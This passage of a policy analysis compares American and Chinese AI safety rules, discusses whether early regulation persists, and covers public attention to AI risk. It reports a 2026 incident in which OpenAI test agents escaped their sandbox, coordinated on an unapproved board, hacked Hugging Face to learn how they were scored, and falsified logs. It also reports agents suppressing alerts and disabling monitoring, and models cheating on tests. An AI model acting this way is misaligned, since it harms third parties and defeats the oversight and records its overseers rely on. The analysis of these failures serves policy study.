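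The list was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, which gives the ministries a record of what is leaving the country before they settle the final rules. The United States, by contrast, used its November chip rule to formally abolish a Biden-era control on exporting model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced that control.

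The figure of 10²⁶ operations also appears in Biden's 2023 order and in the laws of California and New York, and the Chinese ministry says it took account of international practice. ChinaTalk reports that as of 20 October no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this threshold. None had used more than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, partly because American controls keep Chinese companies short of chips. Four Chinese models exceeded 2 trillion parameters. Negotiators could start from the shared threshold in an agreement on frontier models, but if they relied on training operations alone, the agreement would at first restrict American companies and leave every released Chinese model untouched. The United States would therefore almost certainly insist on a second test, such as size or measured ability.

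## Whether either country's rules reduce severe risks

American states have firmer rules on severe risks than China does, while China has much firmer rules on what a chatbot may write. The table covers only rules made for AI. General laws, such as those against hacking, also apply in both countries.

| Danger | Country | Main rule | Binding? | Who tests | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | US | State frontier laws; federal testing before release | State laws only | The company; federal agencies if it agrees | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
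| | China | 2026 policy on agents | No; a mandatory standard is in preparation | The company | None specified |
| Biological misuse | US | State frontier laws | Yes | The company; federal agencies if it agrees | As above |
| | China | Advice in TC260's frameworks | No | No required test | None |
| Loss of control | US | State frontier laws, with reports of some incidents | Yes | The company | As above |
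| | China | TC260's frameworks; 2026 policy on agents | No; a mandatory standard is in preparation | The company | None specified |
| Prohibited content | US | No general rule; state limits on chatbots for children | State limits only | The company | Up to $25,000 per violation in New York |
| | China | 2023 regulation on generative AI, with filing | Yes | The company or a tester it hires; the CAC reviews the results | No approval, or suspension of the service |

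The table can't show whether the rules work. If a model does no harm, a rule may have prevented the harm, the company may have been careful for its own reasons, or the model may have been too weak to do much damage. The last explanation is the least reassuring because it will no longer hold as models improve.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, with officials checking what companies disclose. This approach faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026.

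### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and put the models in a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly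 to learn how the test was scored.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. This matters for regulation because auditors and inspectors would depend on such records.

Hugging Face, rather than any government, detected the attack and shut it down, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

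Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered that condition the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and cost little.

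They wrote in July, and the California official spoke two weeks before METR published its findings. The falsified records make deception easier to prove but don't establish whether the attack materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company could still have decided that it didn't have to report.

The public therefore learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. An auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, but nobody can know whether they would have noticed it in time.

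### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had some warning. Its agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, according to Redwood Research (2026). In early July, a few days before the attack, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The outage led staff to discover that the agents had compromised the service (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)).

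On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed its development, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems. OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

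Under the new procedures, according to Fortune (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or test. An attack like the one in July, which lasted about two and a half days, would then end about an hour after the monitors detected it.

This works only if the monitors notice. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which researchers have found does not always accurately explain its behavior. According to the complaint described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

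No American law required these pauses, so they are evidence that a company can slow down by choice. But OpenAI paused after a public embarrassment, when investigations were likely. It has since asked California to make some of its new practices compulsory, including monitoring models during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a law would hold OpenAI to those practices after the embarrassment fades and place the same burdens on its competitors.

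### Enforcement in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording, and told Nolan (2026) it was "confident" that it had complied.

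No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far. The dispute shows a practical weakness in enforcing companies' own promises, because a company that writes an ambiguous promise can later argue about what it meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem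 every major AI company has found.

The complaint seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and no court has ruled on it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted each person misled, the total could be much larger. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either amount.

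Newsom has also moved towards stricter rules. In September he told state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, emergency shutdown mechanisms and reports on more kinds of loss of control (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published its recommendations on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026), but legislators would have to turn them into law. SB 53 did little to limit the July attack, though the attack may lead to a better law.

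### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on that part in October.

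Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

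This is the clearest evidence on what has prevented a catastrophe so far, and it suggests that neither rules nor companies contributed much. The evidence is limited, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

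SB 53 doesn't require outside reviews like these. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also volunteered for an earlier METR exercise on the risks from agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A company with something serious to hide could decline. Illinois's audit requirement, the first in the country according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), makes it harder to refuse.

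### The 2023 commitments

American companies have a mixed record of keeping their earlier promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The companies earned about half of the available points on average, and 11 got none for protecting their model weights. The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also have scored zero. Still, the public could not have told that company from one that had done nothing.

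Companies can also withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. He also says that the framework it published to comply with the law contains nothing binding on internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sets these criticisms beside Amodei's reply, which lists costly decisions the company made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological information very aggressively. Calvin and Amodei could both be right, since a company can make real sacrifices for safety while remaining free to stop.

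### What China has enforced

China has a much stronger enforcement record, but mostly against other dangers. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, unregistered services and missing labels. This enforcement clearly changed what people could use, though the figures don't show how quickly similar tools came back.

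Chinese regulators can also delay products, as they did with chatbots in 2023. But there is no public record of a Chinese regulator holding back a model because it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or might escape control. Perhaps no model has been dangerous enough, or perhaps officials haven't checked, since the approval tests don't cover these risks.

The closest American case is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its newest models. The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to make them safer.

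China could extend its testing system to severe risks, but it would need much stricter tests. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In aviation, by comparison, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. China's chatbot standard is a partial exception because it has numerical pass marks, but only for content.

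Its samples are too small to rule out rare failures. A company asks a chatbot at least 300 questions that it should refuse. If the chatbot refuses all 300, the company can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time on questions of that kind. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 questions without a failure. Attackers also rephrase their requests. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a harmful request changed whether leading models complied in 5% to 20% of cases.

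### Independent tests of Chinese models

The best public evidence about severe risks from Chinese models comes from outside China's approval system. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, according to NIST. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the test can't show whose safeguards are better.

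Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The best two American models completed it in six and seven of ten. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. Kimi K3's real success rate is uncertain after only ten attempts, and the simulated network was small and had nobody defending it. A real security team might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

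Kimi K3 was therefore less dangerous than its American rivals mainly because it was less capable, and that protection may be temporary. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British institute found the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models was shrinking. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as the institute estimates, they would match the best closed models of July 2026 between about November 2026 and February 2027.

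News reports in August said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment belonging to the British institute. Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test with free software from the institute (Insurance Journal, 2026), but the institute itself was not involved. The model did not try to break into other companies. The institute said that its software had no inherent flaw, that the problem came from how Frontier had set it up, and that the company had provided no evidence for its claims. The incident is weak evidence about Kimi K3, and we can learn little from it about Chinese regulation.

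In a separate incident on 28 July, security staff at the British institute, UK AISI, noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network. UK AISI says it had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' cyber filters to see what they were capable of. Any law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities would also need rules for doing it safely.

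Other research by the institute found that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cheat. The institute's finding suggests that neither country's rules have yet removed this tendency, which contributed to the July attack.

Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, tests Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities and loss of control. Chinese researchers can do this work, but no Chinese rule makes a model's launch depend on the results.

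### Open weights and rules that act at release

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on 23 July, but neither had the power to stop the release, and Moonshot went ahead with it.

Most rules on AI products are written on the assumption that someone stays in control of the product. If officials find a fault in a closed model, the developer can correct it for every user the same day or turn the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair all the copies, as TC260 acknowledges in its 2026 framework. A rule that applies at release can therefore protect against a danger in an open-weight model only if testing finds the danger before the weights are published.

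Both countries' rules also leave gaps in their coverage of Kimi K3. China's chatbot tests don't cover its hacking ability, and by outside estimates no released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A company in California could run the model, or a copy modified to remove its safeguards, without becoming a frontier developer under that law.

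Open weights can help defenders too. The Standard reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the July attack because more restricted American models were less useful. A ban on models like GLM-5.2 would have left the company with worse tools during an emergency.

Closed models can also avoid rules that apply at release, because a company may never release them. The prototype behind the July attack is an example. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's released models and "in some cases" internal ones that might get around oversight. The company says its internal practices go further than the law requires (OpenAI (2026)), but they did not prevent the attack. A rule that covered testing inside companies might have had a better chance of preventing it, but only if officials or auditors could check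 compliance.

### Missing evidence

On the American side, nobody outside OpenAI has published a full account of what its managers knew before July. METR's researchers agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its repairs. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. Bonta's office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. The lawsuit may produce some answers, because a court can order a company to hand over documents.

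The public also doesn't see the summaries that companies send California about the risks from internal use of their models. When the state reports on safety incidents, it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether the law has changed what companies do.

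Much less evidence is available for China. The CAC publishes lists of registered services, but not companies' test results, the applications it refused, or its reasons for refusing them. Outsiders can't tell whether it has ever privately asked a company to fix a dangerous ability. It also publishes no record of any agents escaping from tests at Chinese companies. Moonshot did not respond to journalists' questions about Kimi K3.

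American companies look worse partly because more is known about them. The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own disclosures to the attorney general. A Chinese company with as many incidents might have reported them only to its regulator, or to nobody, and the public record would show none.

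## Whether early rules last

American and Chinese AI rules have so far done little to reduce severe risks, but they could matter a great deal if later governments build on them. Much of the debate over today's AI laws rests on the assumption that later governments will do so. Some historical evidence supports this assumption, but several of the best-known examples have other plausible explanations.

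The usual reason to expect early rules to last is path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that scholars often use the term to mean only that history matters. He reserves it for cases where each step makes another in the same direction more likely. Showing that an AI rule is path dependent in this sense requires finding people who would lose more by abandoning it now than they would have when it was new.

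### Who comes to depend on a rule

Regulators are an example. The CAC's staff now have a registry, a set of tests and years of experience with filings. If China replaced filing with inspections of data centres, much of that experience would lose its value, and another ministry might get the job.

Companies that opposed a rule may defend it once they have paid to comply. A developer that has hired lawyers and engineers to satisfy California's SB 53 has little to gain from replacing it with a different law. OpenAI's proposal to write the state frontier laws into federal law fits this pattern. Illinois's audit requirement also gives AI auditors income that they would lose if the requirement were repealed.

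American judges generally follow earlier decisions, so the first rulings on how far a state can regulate a model built elsewhere could shape many later cases. Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes how the courts read it, but it can't overturn a constitutional ruling just by passing a law. Precedent matters less in China, where earlier judgments do not generally bind courts.

The public also adjusts to early rules. Chinese users have seen labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and some may now assume that an unlabelled video is real. Abolishing the labels would leave those people easier to mislead than if labels had never existed.

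Pierson adds that people who gain authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, so a small early advantage may grow until their opponents stop resisting. A regulator that can delay a company's products, or a company that writes the standards for its own audits, could entrench itself this way even if nobody else benefits.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology*. When a technology is new, a government could change it fairly easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that it is hard to change.

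Suppose 1% of hospitals let an AI system decide which emergency patients to treat first, and researchers need two years to find out whether it does harm. If the number of hospitals using it doubles every two years, 2% will depend on it by the time the researchers know. If the number doubles every six months, 16% will.

Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, its workings are opaque, and it spreads across many sectors at once. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI raised a similar worry in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's worry: policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act.

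The dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds many risks that governments handled well. In some cases the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as with a known pollutant. Regulators understood the risks of nuclear power and aviation less well, but they had a manageable number of facilities to oversee, competent operators and wide agreement that safety standards should be strict.

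Parson lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because people define them too loosely. A single rule for all "AI" will cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones. Frontier models are a more promising target because a few companies train them in large data centres, much as a few companies run nuclear plants. But there is no comparable agreement that AI needs strict safety rules, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators can no longer rely on watching a few facilities.

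Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct after a mistake. He thought better prediction would not solve the problem.

### Arthur's model in small numbers

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), explains how chance can settle a competition between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The same reasoning can apply to rules.

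Imagine countries choose, one at a time, between two standards for testing AI. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A country gets 10 points from the standard it prefers and 5 from the other. It also gets 2 points for every country that already uses the standard it picks, because it can share their auditors and companies already know the tests.

| Country | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Total for A and B |
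|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 5 + 2 = 7 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 10 + 2 = 12 | 5 + 2 = 7 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 10 + 4 = 14 | 5 + 2 = 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 10 + 6 = 16 | 5 + 2 = 7 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 + 2 = 12 | A | 5 and 1 |

The sixth country prefers B but chooses A. Once A leads by three, its extra 6 points outweigh any country's 5-point preference for B, so every later country also chooses A. If three of the early countries had happened to prefer B instead, B could have won.

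Each country's choice moves the lead up or down by one at random until one standard leads by three and locks in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the mathematics. With a threshold of three, lock-in happens after nine countries on average. Both standards start with an even chance of winning, but the first country's choice raises its standard's chance to two in three.

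The offer needed to reverse A's lead grows quickly. Slightly more than 1 point could have persuaded the sixth country to choose B. If A had 14 users and B still had one, the next country that preferred B would get 33 points from A and 12 from B, so the offer would have to exceed 21 points. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, points out that small subsidies are useless at that stage. The winner may also be the worse option in the long run.

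All this depends on an option becoming more attractive as more people use it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a line benefits from using the same track width as its neighbours. AI rules may work the other way. A country that used lax rules to attract developers might gain less from them as more countries did the same. In Arthur's model, such diminishing returns let both options survive.

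### One authority can repeal a law

Arthur also uses the example of an island where drivers can choose either side of the road. Once most people drive on the left, small rewards for individuals won't move them to the right. But a government can move everybody at once. Sweden did so one morning in September 1967, although voters had rejected the change by a large majority in 1955.

Laws are easier to undo than a standard typewriter keyboard layout. Donald Trump revoked 91 of Joe Biden's executive orders in January and February 2025, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. He cancelled 67 of them, including the main one on AI, with one order.

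Pierson nevertheless thinks that political choices are harder to reverse than market ones. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that markets seldom stay stuck with an inferior technology, because investors can profit from backing a better one. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a better constitution or buy shares in it. Politicians also tend to think about the next election, voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and most legislatures make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

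Evidence from close referendums in American states supports Pierson on how long policies last, but less clearly on why. A policy that barely passed is probably much like one that barely failed, so the two can be fairly compared. Among more than 800 such policies since 1900, just under 80% of those that narrowly passed were in force after a century, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. There is little sign that the winning policies gained support over time. People seem to have stopped thinking about the issue, so nobody bothered to change the law.

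Even executive orders last longer than Trump's revocations suggest. Presidents have revoked about a quarter of them. They are less likely to revoke orders that immediately moved government property or staff, perhaps because cancelling the order would not undo the move. Similarly, a ban on publishing a model's weights would not remove copies already released.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

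American utilities settled early on light-water reactors, a type the navy had developed for submarines. Economists often cite this as a case of lock-in, though critics dispute many such examples. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators tightened the rules, and the industry stopped growing. The popular explanation is that the accident and the new rules caused the industry's collapse.

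Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The industry already had serious problems with costs and competition. More recently, cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand have contributed to the decline, according to Physics Today. The safety rules may have further weakened the industry, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused its decline.

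The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that a Republican Congress attacked the nuclear safety rules in the 1990s. In May 2025, Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to speed up licensing. Parson finds that precaution has lasted because it is built into the plants' equipment, training and routines. If AI works the same way, monitoring that a company builds into its training systems may outlast a duty to publish a yearly report.

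Strict rules can also do harm that people overlook. Parson cites estimates that the radiation from Three Mile Island will cause no deaths, while pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010. Nuclear rules made the country less safe to the extent that they kept coal plants running.

### Genetically modified crops

In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies could regulate genetically modified (GM) crops under existing laws. In 1990 the European Community adopted a separate approval system for them. American farmers now use GM seed for more than 90% of their maize, soybeans and cotton. European farmers grow hardly any GM crops except one type of maize, mainly in Spain.

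Early rules alone don't explain why the two societies diverged on GM crops. European authorities approved several GM crops under the 1990 system and stopped only in 1998. Two years earlier, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. The law was the same before and after the scare, so public distrust must explain much of the change.

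By the late 1990s American farmers had planted tens of millions of acres of GM crops and had a strong reason to defend them, while few European farmers grew any. The early American rules probably lasted partly because they let farmers come to depend on these crops before the public became worried. China's AI Plus plan and America's "try-first" policy could have the same effect with AI, whether or not anybody intends it.

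### Section 230 and the internet

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated what people wrote. Companies that moderated nothing seemed safer from such lawsuits. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of what other people post.

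Judges then broadened the protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against AOL by Kenneth Zeran, whose phone number had appeared in a hoax advertisement for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. The court ruled that AOL was protected even though Zeran had told it about the hoax. Other courts followed the decision, and companies built services for billions of users on the assumption that they would not be liable for users' posts.

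Congress added an exception for sex trafficking to Section 230 in 2018. Trump and Biden both called for the law's repeal in 2020, yet five years later Congress still had not agreed on a replacement. One reason is that the industry depends on the law. Another is that many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more posts, while many Republicans wanted them to remove fewer. That disagreement might have kept the law in place even without a powerful industry behind it.

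Its effect on the internet is also uncertain. The European Union gave websites a weaker form of protection in 2000 and produced far fewer large platforms, but American companies also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language.

A federal law that overrode state AI rules could last for similar reasons. Its opponents might fail to agree on a replacement.

### China's internet controls

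China's filing system for AI models grew out of its internet controls. In 2000 the State Council required websites to register or obtain a licence. In 2018 regulators required security assessments for online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The 2023 regulation on generative AI uses the same phrase to define which services need an assessment and an algorithm filing.

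The Party's wish to control information probably explains why the government regulates political content at all. A sceptic could go further and say that it fully explains both sets of rules, and that officials would have created a filing system for chatbots in 2023 even if they had never had one for websites.

It explains less well why the same regulator and methods came to cover so much else. The CAC led on AI because it already had relevant powers and staff, and its tests concentrate on the content it knew how to control. The mandatory standard for agents will provide better evidence of path dependence. If drafters write new tests for escape and sabotage, the old system will have been a useful base. If the tests mostly ask agents about forbidden topics, habit will be the more likely explanation for keeping the old methods.

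### When countries change direction

Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, but the threshold it made prominent, 10²⁶ training operations, has survived because others adopted it. Legislators needed a number, and using a familiar one meant they didn't have to argue for a new one.

Countries can also change places in how strictly they regulate. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that the United States generally regulated health and environmental risks more strictly than Europe from about 1960 to 1990. For example, it restricted the ozone-depleting gases in spray cans earlier than most of Europe. After 1990, Europe became stricter on many new risks, including GM crops and chemicals. Vogel attributes the change to differences in public alarm about risks, more polarised politics in the United States, and European officials' greater willingness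 to act before the evidence was conclusive.

Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared a much wider range of risks in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) and found a far smaller shift. Vogel may have relied too much on famous disputes. Even if he is right only about those disputes, the United States' strict rules of the 1970s did not commit it to strict rules for the next technology.

Europe may now be changing course again. In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues, though some transparency rules took effect on time. Colorado repealed its AI law before the courts had decided whether it was valid. AI rules seem easiest to reverse before they take effect, when few people have invested in them.

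### How rules spread to other countries

A rule could also last if other countries adopt it. The University of Turku comparison describes the "Brussels Effect", in which multinational companies follow EU rules everywhere because making separate products for each market would cost too much. California could have a similar influence on frontier models, since a company that tests a model for California has little reason to test it differently for Texas.

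China spreads its technology partly through open-weight models. Experts at a Brookings forum in July 2026 suggested that these releases had done more than Chinese diplomacy to build AI capacity abroad, and noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models or mixing them with American ones. A bank in Nairobi that downloads such a model may get some of the effects of its training to avoid discussing Tiananmen, but not the CAC's filing system, keyword lists or inspectors. The bank can also retrain the model, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the political censorship.

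American exports can create a stronger tie when they include chips and data centres, and Washington can attach conditions to the sale. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The initiative had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, but several experts at the forum questioned what it offers, since it has no public roadmap. After the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, many signatories also wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models. Fear of a sudden cut-off gives countries a reason to keep a Chinese alternative ready.

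China's most ambitious attempt to shape foreign rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. Xi Jinping said in November 2025 that the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. No Western countries and few African ones took part, and experts at the forum saw more publicity than firm commitments.

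Under Arthur's model, the 29 signatures matter only if each one makes membership more useful to the next country. Shared tests that let a company sell in every member state would do that, unlike a declaration of friendship. Neither government has yet given other countries enough reason to copy its rules, as opposed to buying its chips or downloading its models.

### Whether fast progress makes early rules last longer

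The details of AI rules, such as chatbot tests and computing thresholds, go out of date quickly because the technology advances so fast. New dangers can also change politicians' minds, as Mythos did in Washington. Each big change in the technology partly reopens the competition between standards that Arthur described, because experience with the old standard is worth less.

The institutions behind the rules may become harder to change. Organisations can come to depend on AI before anyone knows its effects, as in the hospital example, and the people who benefit from this dependence may gain the power to defend it. The same process could make the gradual disempowerment described earlier difficult to reverse.

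Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AI could eventually make some choices last far longer than any in history. Past regimes changed because rulers died, their successors wanted different things and outsiders interfered. With AGI, a government could train a system to interpret and enforce a constitution and put it in charge of automated police and armed forces. The government could store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two countries might enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify the other's systems.

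This would require an AI that reliably keeps the goals it is given, which developers cannot yet guarantee. It would also require a ruler, or a balance of power between rulers, that no rival could overturn. Without both, politics would keep changing for the usual reasons. The argument therefore gives reason to worry mainly about who holds power when such systems arrive, and only indirectly about a disclosure law passed in 2025.

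How much today's rules matter in the distant future therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, Chinese and American officials will probably face it with roughly the agencies, powers and habits they have now. If it takes several decades, their successors will have had many chances to change these, though the record of close referendums suggests that they may not do so unless something renews public attention to the subject.

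## Why the public has paid limited attention to AI risk

Voters can push politicians to change early rules, but only if they treat the subject as a priority. Since at least 2023, pollsters have found that many Americans express concern about AI when asked, but that far fewer treat it as a priority when they vote, talk or act.

### Expecting extinction, voting on other things

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

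These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI top priority. About two-thirds of the people who gave it top priority therefore had some other reason, though this fraction is rough because the 2% amounts to about 60 respondents.

Saying that the public doesn't care about AI would be too strong. A survey respondent who could choose only two issues might pick health care and the cost of living and still care a good deal about AI. Others may have called extinction "likely" to express dislike of AI, without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up.

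### Why the polls seem to disagree

Measured attention to AI in other polls ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of voters, largely because the questions differ. Gallup asks Americans every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, as the July questionnaire from Gallup (2026) shows. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, AI still had no category of its own in September, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1%. The test is demanding because people must think of AI unprompted and name it ahead of everything else.

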